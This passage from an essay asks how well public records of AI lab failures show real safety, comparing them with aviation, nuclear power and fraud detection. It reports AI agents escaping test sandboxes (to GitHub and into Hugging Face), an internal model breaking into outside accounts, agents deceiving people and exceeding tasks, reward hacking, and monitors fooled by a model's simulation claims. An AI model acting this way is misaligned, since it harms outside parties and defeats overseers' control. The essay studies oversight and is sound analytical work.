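In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

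Anthropic's search is much more informative than silence because the company published both the number of transcripts and the method. The search found all four known cases again, which is a useful check, but because it was designed after those cases, it may be better at finding similar ones than new kinds. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst of the four because they also treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true.

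Outsiders who collect near misses are also less likely to find the ones that were concealed well. Aviation has confidential reporting for pilots and crews, while METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers cases in which AI agents knowingly went beyond their task or deceived someone. In 25 cases the agent did both. In none did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all of them. That holds for the listed cases, but a case in which an agent successfully erased its logs would be much less likely to be included.

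### Reading luck as success

People who hear about a near miss may draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

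In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive, although the stated odds of damage were the same. If the odds are unknown, surviving a risk can be a reason to lower one's estimate of it, but these participants had been told the odds.

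*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a 2012 paper by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, found that people became complacent when a near miss looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when it looked like a disaster that almost happened.

These decisions were hypothetical, so they don't show how often real engineers make the same mistake. But something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Before a model escaped to GitHub, earlier models given the same kind of task had looked for a hole in the sandbox, failed to find one, and given up. Someone who looked only at the results would have seen only that the sandbox held. Mowshowitz thinks that a model looking for a way out should have been alarming even when it failed.

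Unlike NASA, labs can study a near miss by running it again. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into other organisations' accounts, identified them as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop was not a reliable safeguard.

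## Assessments with fixed questions and estimates of undetected failures

People who list a lab's failures usually choose them after they know how things turned out. Assessors can avoid this by writing a set of questions in advance and asking every lab the same ones. This still leaves out failures nobody has found, but assessors can estimate how many there are by comparing periods or companies with more and less scrutiny, or by using the overlap between separate lists of failures.

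### Three scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test their models for dangerous abilities and how well they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average across areas on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

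In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had agreed to eight commitments drawn up in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

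*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, from its training data to who uses it. Seven companies wrote reports for the researchers, who gathered evidence on the other six themselves and scored all 13. The companies fell into three groups, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15.

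| Company | Safety index (2026) | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | Transparency index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 80.0% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 83.3% | Middle group |
| Google (DeepMind in the safety index) | 2.01 (C) | 76.7% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 66.7% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | Not included | Not included |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | Not included | Middle group |
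| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Not included | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Not included | Middle group |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not included | Bottom group |
| Microsoft | Not included | 73.3% | Declined |
| Amazon | Not included | 66.7% | Middle group |
| IBM | Not included | 53.3% | 95 |
| Apple | Not included | 13.3% | Declined |

The other eight companies in the White House study scored between 36.7 and 50 percent, and the average for all 16 was about 53 percent. The average on the transparency index was about 41 out of 100.

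### How far the scores match the episodes

The scorecards support the general complaint that labs fall short. No company got an A in any area of the safety index, and the highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, was a D+. The graders, who were asked to apply an absolute standard rather than compare companies with each other, called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

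The White House study uses a standard that the companies had accepted, and none of them fully met it. But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. A company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly.

The scorecards give less support to the idea that a longer list of episodes means a less careful lab. OpenAI accounted for eight of the ten episodes in the earlier table of how failures became public, yet it came first in the White House study and second in the safety index. Apple had no episodes in that table and came last in the White House study. This mismatch is probably partly because the length of OpenAI's list is a poor measure of its care, and partly because the scorecards mostly reward good paperwork.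 The two kinds of evidence agree for xAI, the company behind Grok, which failed the safety index and tied for last on transparency.

The safety index also allows a rough test of whether its grades predict failures, because its evidence stopped five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The graders had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first in the other five areas. By September those two labs had disclosed the most serious known escapes from test environments. This counts against the index as a guide to containment, although its risk assessment grade covers which dangers a lab tests for, not whether the tests are secure. No one can tell whether the low-scoring labs had fewer escapes or just didn't look for them.

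Small gaps between labs mean very little. In the White House study, OpenAI scored 25 points to Anthropic's 24, but the two scorers had initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. On the safety index, Anthropic leads by 0.38, about one step on the grading scale. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the seven experts agreed on the labs' order.

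Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Meta's score halved, but the researchers had rewritten the test in between. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others had become stricter. The size of the overall drop is therefore weak evidence of how much companies changed. There was some real backsliding. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

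### Who chooses the questions

Fixing the questions in advance prevents a critic from picking whichever failures look worst, but the choice of questions can still decide which company scores highest. In the White House study, four of the 30 points were for labelling AI-generated sound and images. The eight companies that made no such models got all four points anyway, as many as Apple earned in total. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, was worth only three points, and 11 of the 16 companies got none of them.

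The transparency index gives a point for disclosing how much water a company used in training and another for disclosing its organisation chart. Both are worth knowing, but they have little to do with whether a model can escape from a test, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that it is the most careful company in the industry. One indicator in the safety index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The index therefore measures political views as well as practices, and a lab that thinks a prohibition is a mistake loses credit.

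Assessments with fixed questions omit some important ones because outsiders couldn't answer them. The Future of Life Institute designed its indicators around what companies disclose, and it cites spending on the security of model weights as something it can't assess. It also acknowledges that its report may give safety culture too little weight because culture is hard to measure. Asking every company the same questions doesn't help outsiders assess what they can't observe.

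### Graders who read the news

The experts who grade the labs also know about their scandals, and in the safety index this is partly deliberate. The 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses, and the institute used investigative journalism to find practices that companies hadn't disclosed. The index can't provide fully independent confirmation of a list of episodes, because some of the same episodes went into the grades.

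Knowledge of the episodes may also affect the other grades. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, so an expert angry about one scandal could mark a lab down across a whole area without breaking any rules. Some of them also have well-known views. David Krueger, for example, initiated a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure", which is a legitimate aim but gives it a reason to prefer harsh grades.

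There could be a bias in the other direction for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that safety organisations hesitate to criticise the company because they have close personal ties to it and hope for its money. The Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic, so it isn't neutral, and the institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest. But Anthropic's lead is small enough that even a mild bias in its favour could account for it.

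The White House study is the cleanest of the three in this respect. Wang and colleagues published the reasons and sources for all 480 scores, and they excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. That exclusion lets companies control the evidence. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that contradicted them. That rule makes the record of a lab with a good communications department look better than it is.

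The three scorecards are also less independent than they look. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study's method came from an earlier edition of the index. All three depend heavily on documents that the companies wrote.

### What the companies object to

Mistral, which came last in the safety index, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some force for indicators that depend on the company controlling how people use its model. It is weaker for indicators about publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, since an open developer can publish these as easily as a closed one. Z.ai and Alibaba also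 release open models, and both scored higher than xAI.

Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't return the institute's survey. This may partly explain their low scores, because the institute had less information about them and because answering the survey is one of the indicators. The unravelling argument implies that a lab with good answers would have wanted to give them, but a lab may also not respond because it sees no reason to help an organisation that wants to put pressure on it.

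Companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave Wan and colleagues different reasons. One said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. The complaint about time has some merit. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into filling in the form.

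### When the answers can't be checked

Fixed questions work best when the answers mean the same thing at every lab. Answers to one of the most important questions, whether a model has dangerous abilities, often don't. Labs publish test results and conclude that the model is safe enough to release, but the results depend on how hard the lab tried to get the model to perform. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes giving the model the right tools and enough attempts.

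The same test can give very different results depending on how it is run and scored. Meta once reported a low score on a set of hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with a better set-up, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.24 from its model Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. A scorecard could correctly record that all three labs tested for dangerous abilities without showing that some of the tests were much too easy for the labs to pass.

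Outsiders can't judge even a sound result unless the lab has decided what would count as a failure. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't explain what result would have shown that they had reached that point.

These examples have to be hand-picked at present, because a systematic comparison would require details of each lab's set-up that labs mostly don't disclose. Outsiders can use only the cases where something happens to be visible, which brings back the selection that fixed questions were supposed to remove. The visible errors make the labs' testing look bad, but nobody knows whether the hidden tests are better or worse.

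Outsiders can avoid some of this by running the tests themselves. Gray Swan, a safety startup, runs 17 benchmarks on models from many developers, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In its test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Two other Google models did best in its test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A reader who saw only one of these tests would misjudge Google's models. Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests independently, though it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests. Such results are good evidence about a lab's products, but they can't show whether anyone at the lab ignored a warning.

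### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

To estimate how many failures stay hidden, researchers need a case where scrutiny suddenly increases. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms until it collapsed in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron. All its other clients had to find new auditors. These auditors, along with investors and journalists, had good reason to check the old accounts carefully.

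Andersen's clients had to change auditors whether they were honest or not. This matters because a company that changes voluntarily may be doing so because it has something to hide or its old auditor has become suspicious.

Suppose we compare 1,000 former Andersen clients with 1,000 similar companies that had other auditors. If closer scrutiny reveals 99 frauds in the first group, ordinary scrutiny reveals 33 in the second, and both groups committed fraud equally often, then ordinary scrutiny finds at most a third of all frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found about this ratio in the real data. They concluded that only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times, and that about 10 percent of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any given year (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 14 percent).

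The estimate of hidden fraud is a minimum because the closer scrutiny may also have missed some cases. If it found only three-quarters of the frauds, each invented group would have had 132, and ordinary scrutiny would have caught a quarter of them instead of a third.

The main assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. This is open to doubt, since Enron was one of them. If they had committed fraud twice as often as other companies, half the difference in exposure would come from the extra fraud, and the share of fraud normally detected would be two-thirds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared the clients with other companies before the collapse and found no sign that they were more prone to fraud.

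Applying the one-in-three figure to AI labs would be a mistake, because fraud is deliberate and listed companies have to publish audited accounts. But the method could be useful, and Anthropic's search of its logs after OpenAI's breach already resembles it. The search found four serious incidents, none of which Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had caught. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 53 percent, by the formula used earlier for a record without failures. That limit would be higher if the four incidents shared a cause. Another limitation is that Anthropic did the search itself.

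There are too few frontier labs to compare a group that gets extra scrutiny with a group that doesn't, but there are many test runs. An outside auditor could thoroughly examine a random sample of them and see what share of the failures the lab's own alarms had caught. This would give an estimate of how often failures are noticed, the part of the reporting filter that outsiders know least about. The sample would have to be large if serious failures are rare.

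### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't see them all at once. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more. If half of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 30 incidents, another has 20, and 10 appear on both. Half of the second list is also on the first, so the first list seems to cover about half of everything. That gives a total of 60:

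estimated total = (30 × 20) / 10 = 60

Together, the two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 would be missing from both. Drug regulators hear of only some side effects, so they similarly have to estimate how many go unreported.

The calculation requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. The two main AI incident databases are not independent, because both rely on the news. Both will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, and they will miss any failure that no journalist hears about. Famous incidents make the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too small.

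The error can be serious. Suppose there are 160 incidents, 16 famous and 144 obscure. Each list includes 12 of the famous ones, and nine of those appear on both. The first list also has 18 obscure incidents and the second has eight, with one in common. The lists then contain 30 and 20 incidents and share 10, as before. The formula still gives 60, which is 100 too few.

Sloppy matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If one database calls an event a breach and the other files it under the name of a model, a researcher may not realise that the two entries describe the same event. Missing five of the 10 matches would double the estimate to 120. Duplicate entries also inflate it, and the OECD's software is known to produce them. For carefully cleaned lists based on news, though, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so the public record probably makes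 the labs look better than they are.

It is unclear whether anyone has published an estimate for AI labs using this method or the fraud study's. Mengesha and colleagues, who worked with both news-based databases, treated the recorded cases as a minimum and estimated the total from figures on chatbot use instead.

A more promising pair of lists would come from sources that find failures in different ways, such as a lab's internal alarms and reports from outsiders whose systems its agents have touched. The overlap between them would depend less on which failures make good stories. But a failure that left no trace outside the lab could never appear on the second list, so we could not tell from the overlap how many such failures there were.

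## The early safety record of aviation

A crash that kills someone is hard to hide, so almost all deaths in early aviation are on record. Safe flights are harder to count, and newspaper readers heard little about them. *America in the Air*, an article from the late 1920s, noted that a year in which American planes flew nearly 50 million miles had been worth "only a few paragraphs".

The first person to die in an aeroplane crash was a passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. He died of his injuries after a propeller broke on 17 September 1908, while Orville Wright was demonstrating his aeroplane to the US Army. So few people had flown as passengers by then that a passenger death rate would have been very high and almost meaningless.

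### The air mail pilots

The US Post Office flew its own mail from August 1918 to 1927 and left records of deaths and distance flown. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* lists 43 deaths, with the date and cause of each. Thirty-four of the dead were pilots, and the rest were mostly mechanics and helpers. The US Postal Service's *Airmail History in Pictures, 1918–1928* also gives 34 pilot deaths, out of about 200 pilots.

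The figure of one pilot in six counts all pilots equally, though they served for very different lengths of time. USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* lists one man who joined and left on the same day in August 1920, and others who flew for seven years. Miles flown are a better denominator, and Aviation's *Development of Air Transport Activities* (1929) gives them by year. Its years appear to run from July to June, so the table groups the deaths the same way.

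| Year to June | Miles flown | Pilots who died | Miles per pilot death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 160,066 | 2 | 80,000 |
| 1920 | 549,244 | 6 | 92,000 |
| 1921 | 1,554,985 | 13 | 120,000 |
| 1922 | 1,537,927 | 1 | 1,538,000 |
| 1923 | 1,590,637 | 3 | 530,000 |
| 1924 | 1,522,763 | 4 | 381,000 |
| 1925 | 2,076,764 | 2 | 1,038,000 |

Deaths per mile in the service had fallen slightly by 1921, though someone who counted only deaths would have thought at the time that it was getting much more dangerous. The rate then fell a great deal. One pilot died for every 108,000 miles in the first three years and one for every 673,000 in the next four. These death rates are a little too high, because some of the men died on practice or unauthorised flights whose miles may not be in the total.

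Several popular claims about the pilots don't survive a check against the names:

- Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* has six pilots dying in the first week, and a Postal Service newsletter has repeated it. The first pilot on the list died on 16 December 1918, seven months after the service began. *Airmail*, a 2008 account by the Postal Service's historian, calls deaths in the early months rare.
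- Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) counts three deaths in 1919 and nine in 1920 among the first 40 pilots. Nine pilots did die in 1920, but five of them had joined that year, when the service had already hired well over 40.
- Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail* gives 15 deaths for 1920 in a passage about pilots. That is the right number for all staff.

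The "first week" claim may confuse the early service with events in 1934, when the Army briefly took over the mail and lost about six pilots by the end of its first week. All three errors make the early service look deadlier than it was, as one would expect of stories that people retell because they are alarming.

The Post Office was selective in its choice of safety figures. The New Zealand Herald's *Air Mail Service* (1922) reported in August 1922 that the service had flown for a full year and 1.75 million miles without a fatal accident. According to *Air Mail Completes Year Without a Single Fatality* (1922), the year began on 16 July 1921, the day the pilot Howard Smith crashed and died. The next pilot died less than eight weeks after the year ended.

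The improvement was still real, since at the earlier rate about 16 pilots would have died over 1.75 million miles. But by the rule of three, having no deaths over that distance only rules out rates worse than about one death per 583,000 miles. Over the following three years the rate was one per 577,000, so the year without deaths was partly luck.

Even a count of deaths depends on which deaths are included. Time magazine reported that the service had only one fatal accident in the first nine months of 1924, but the list has two. The second pilot died on an unauthorised flight over a colleague's funeral, which the Post Office may not have considered an air mail accident.

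Near misses were far more common than deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants, Carried U.S. Mail* (1993) reports 6,500 forced landings in the first five years, or about one every 830 miles. About 25 pilots died in that time, about one for every 260 forced landings. A list of fatal crashes would have omitted nearly all of these landings and made the aircraft look more reliable than they were.

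### From air mail to airlines

The risk to passengers is harder to assess. As late as October 1929, *Aviation* had no passenger-mile figures for American airlines, so its readers could not have worked out the danger of a trip. Federal statistics show more than 20 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 and about 5 in 1935. The risk of death on a 500-mile trip was therefore about 1 in 10,000 in 1930 and 1 in 40,000 in 1935.

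Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, calls deaths per passenger-mile "a troubled statistic". Most crashes happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one, and an airline can improve its rate per mile simply by flying further. Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, divides passenger deaths by boardings instead. That gives the chance that someone holding a boarding pass will die on the flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports his worldwide figures:

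| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 over this half-century. IATA, the airlines' association, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. But figures for a single year vary widely. Accidents killed seven people among four billion passengers in 2017, while a single Air India crash killed 241 people on board in June 2025.

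### How the industry learned from crashes

Barnett attributes the improvement to better technology and training and to the work of regulators and investigators, but his study measured the trend rather than its causes. Several reforms overlapped with each other and with the arrival of jets, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, though it is easier to say what each one allowed people to find out.

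Before 1926, no federal law required American pilots to hold a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection. The Air Commerce Act of that year made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, inspecting aircraft and investigating accidents. The air mail's safety record had already improved sixfold by then, so licensing cannot explain the improvement. USPS attributes it to trial and error, as daily flying exposed faults in design and maintenance.

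The Department of Commerce at first withheld most of its findings about individual crashes. In March 1931 an airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing all eight people on board, including Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. Public pressure then forced the department to reveal what it knew about the aircraft's wooden wings.

The department also had to judge its own work, because it ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by. When Senator Bronson Cutting died in a crash in 1935, the department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress set up an independent Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Roosevelt abolished it two years later. Its modern successor, the National Transportation Safety Board, was founded in 1967 and became fully independent in 1975. Courts may not use the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in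 a lawsuit for damages, which helps to keep learning from a crash separate from deciding who is to blame for it.

The Comet inquiry shows what a thorough investigation could add. The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and the airline grounded the rest. Engineers could not find the cause, so they made some 60 changes to cover every cause they could imagine, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

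Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the plane had actually made, the cabin split open at the corner of a window. Repeated pressure had cracked the metal, a process called fatigue. In De Havilland's own fatigue tests, a section had lasted more than 16,000 cycles, but the company had previously put that section under much higher pressure, which happened to toughen the metal around the weak points. The company had tested honestly, but its result was wrong because the toughened section no longer matched the aircraft it sold.

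David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the Comet crashes, thought that a cockpit recording would have spared investigators much of the guesswork. He built a prototype recorder in the late 1950s, and regulators in several countries began to require recorders over the following decade. Before then, investigators often had no evidence of a crew's last minutes. The record of one air mail crash, which killed three men in February 1921, gives only "Cause unknown" beside the pilot's name.

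### Reports from pilots who survived

All these methods relied on crashes for evidence. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

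The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting such mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in descriptions, and NASA's analysts phone them for more detail if they need it. The analysts then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender and enter only the anonymous version in the database.

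Senders also get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. The part of the form returned to the pilot proves the pilot reported in time.

People have sent in about two million reports. Most describe events that harmed nobody and that no journalist or investigator would otherwise have heard of. Anonymity makes reporting much less embarrassing, and immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to be candid.

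The same incentives make the counts useless as rates. NASA warns that reports are voluntary and that their number is only a minimum, so 800 reports of planes at the wrong altitude mean at least 800 such errors. Pilots have more reason to file a report when they know radar recorded their mistake than when nobody saw it. An industry with such a system, like a lab that reports on itself, gets a longer list of failures without being any less safe.

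### A list compiled in 1930

A critic in 1930 could have assembled a terrible list of crashes, but would have been badly wrong to forecast the distant future from it. At the 1930 risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, 400,000 of the four billion passengers of 2017 would have died, instead of seven. The miles-per-death figures already showed improvement, but the critic could not have learned from a list of crashes how long that improvement would last.

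The list would have worked much better as a judgement on the makers and operators of the time. Fire played a part in about half of the 43 air mail deaths. In September 1920, two of the service's all-metal JL aircraft caught fire in the air within two weeks of each other, killing four men. The service was still flying the type in February 1921, when a crash of unknown cause killed three more. Managers also pressed pilots to fly in bad weather, and in July 1919 the pilots went on strike after the service dismissed two of them for refusing to take off in fog.

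By 1930, though, the list would have been out of date. Thirty of the 43 deaths happened before August 1921, and the service no longer flew. A critic who used the list against the airlines of 1930 would have been judging them by another operator's record from nearly ten years earlier.

The events of 1934 suggest that the number of deaths depended partly on the operator, not only on how primitive aircraft were. President Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts over alleged favouritism and gave the work to the Army. As Baltazar recounts in *Airmail Comes of Age*, Army pilots had little practice at night or in bad weather, and their aircraft were obsolete. Twelve died before the mail went back to the airlines.

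The Air Force Historical Foundation's *June 1, 1934* gives the distance as 1.5 million miles, or one death per 125,000 miles, which is about as bad as the Post Office's rate in 1921. Excluding the three of the twelve who died on familiarisation flights, the rate is still about four times the Post Office's average for 1922 to 1925. The weather was dreadful that winter, so preparation was not the only difference. Still, thirteen years of progress in aviation had made flying little safer for an operator that was not ready to use it.

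### What a good average can hide

Differences between operators persisted after flying became safe. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, new companies began to fly jets. According to *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, most of them had perfect records between 1979 and 1986, yet as a group their death risk per flight was twelve times that of the established airlines. Each was too small for a clean record to be strong evidence of safety. The national average kept improving, but the newcomers' crashes reduced the gain by nearly half.

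Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, the year in which only seven passengers died. It had a new system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. An FAA analysis then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

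The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then, so its rate was about four fatal crashes per million flights, more than twenty times the industry's rate in 2024. Because two crashes are a small sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per million, but even 0.5 is nearly three times the industry's rate.

Both MAX crashes fall within 2018–2022, the safest period in Barnett's table. His breakdown by country wouldn't have revealed Boeing's part in them either. According to MIT News, the two safest groups of countries had 153 passenger deaths in total in those years, and neither group includes Indonesia or Ethiopia. The MAX deaths are therefore counted in the third and most dangerous group, although investigators traced much of the fault to the American company that designed the aircraft.

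## The early safety record of nuclear power

The early record of nuclear accidents is less complete than the record of air crashes. A reactor accident, unlike a fatal air crash, can happen without anyone outside the site noticing, and many early reactors belonged to weapons programmes, which kept most of their work secret.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. The fuel keeps producing heat even after operators stop this reaction, so they have to keep cooling it. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt (called a core melt) and release radioactive material.

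### Seven accidents

| Accident | Kind of reactor | Cause | Harm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Canada, 1952 | Research | Operator errors and faulty control rods | Badly damaged core, no deaths | Prompt |
| EBR-I, Idaho, 1955 | Research | A test that ran with too little cooling | Partly melted core, no injuries | The following spring |
| Windscale, England, 1957 | Military | Fire during routine heating of the core | Radioactive fallout, later blamed for up to about 240 cancers | Prompt, but the inquiry's full report stayed secret until 1988 |
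| SL-1, Idaho, 1961 | Military | A crewman pulled a control rod too far out by hand | All three crew died | Prompt |
| Fermi 1, Michigan, 1966 | Commercial demonstration | A loose metal plate blocked the coolant | Two fuel assemblies partly melted, no injuries | Prompt, but finding the plate took about a year |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 | Commercial | A candle used to look for air leaks started a fire | Burnt safety cables, undamaged core | Prompt |
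| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | Commercial | A valve stuck open, and confused operators cut the emergency cooling | About half the core melted, no deaths clearly linked to it | Prompt, but the extent of the melting emerged only in the 1980s |

Four of the seven reactors were for research or military use. They are a poor reference class for commercial plants because their operators were often trying out new designs or, as at EBR-I, deliberately testing the limits of one. Designers still learned from these reactors. According to a presentation summarised in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), EBR-I led to a rule that any rise in a reactor's power must tend to slow the reaction. Windscale encouraged designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world.

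Failure rates are usually calculated per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The published totals used below cover only power reactors, so they can't provide a failure rate for research or military reactors.

### Windscale and Kyshtym

The authorities could not completely hide the fire at Windscale, which made plutonium for British bombs, because they had to pour away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a shortened version of the official inquiry because he feared that the full report would make the United States less willing to share its nuclear secrets. The government released the full report in January 1988, under the rule that opened state papers after thirty years.

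Eleven days before the fire began, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals after its cooling failed. The explosion contaminated thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out over the following months and years. The Soviet government said nothing in public. The CIA soon picked up reports of an accident but kept them secret too.

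In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the explosion in a British magazine. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as "rubbish". The Soviet Union admitted the accident in 1989, 32 years after it happened.

A list of nuclear accidents compiled in 1975 would have omitted Kyshtym and described Windscale incompletely, making the industry look safer than it was. But both sites made material for weapons, so they are weaker evidence of secrecy at commercial plants. In 1979, television crews reached Three Mile Island, a commercial plant, within hours of the accident.

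Records of accidents at power reactors still have gaps. Governments must report events above a certain severity to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the public can see each report for only 12 months, and the IAEA publishes no historical list. The agency's job also includes promoting nuclear power, which gives it a reason not to publicize accidents.

### The forecast of 1975

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts about the chance of a disaster in which the main cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they estimated it at about one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

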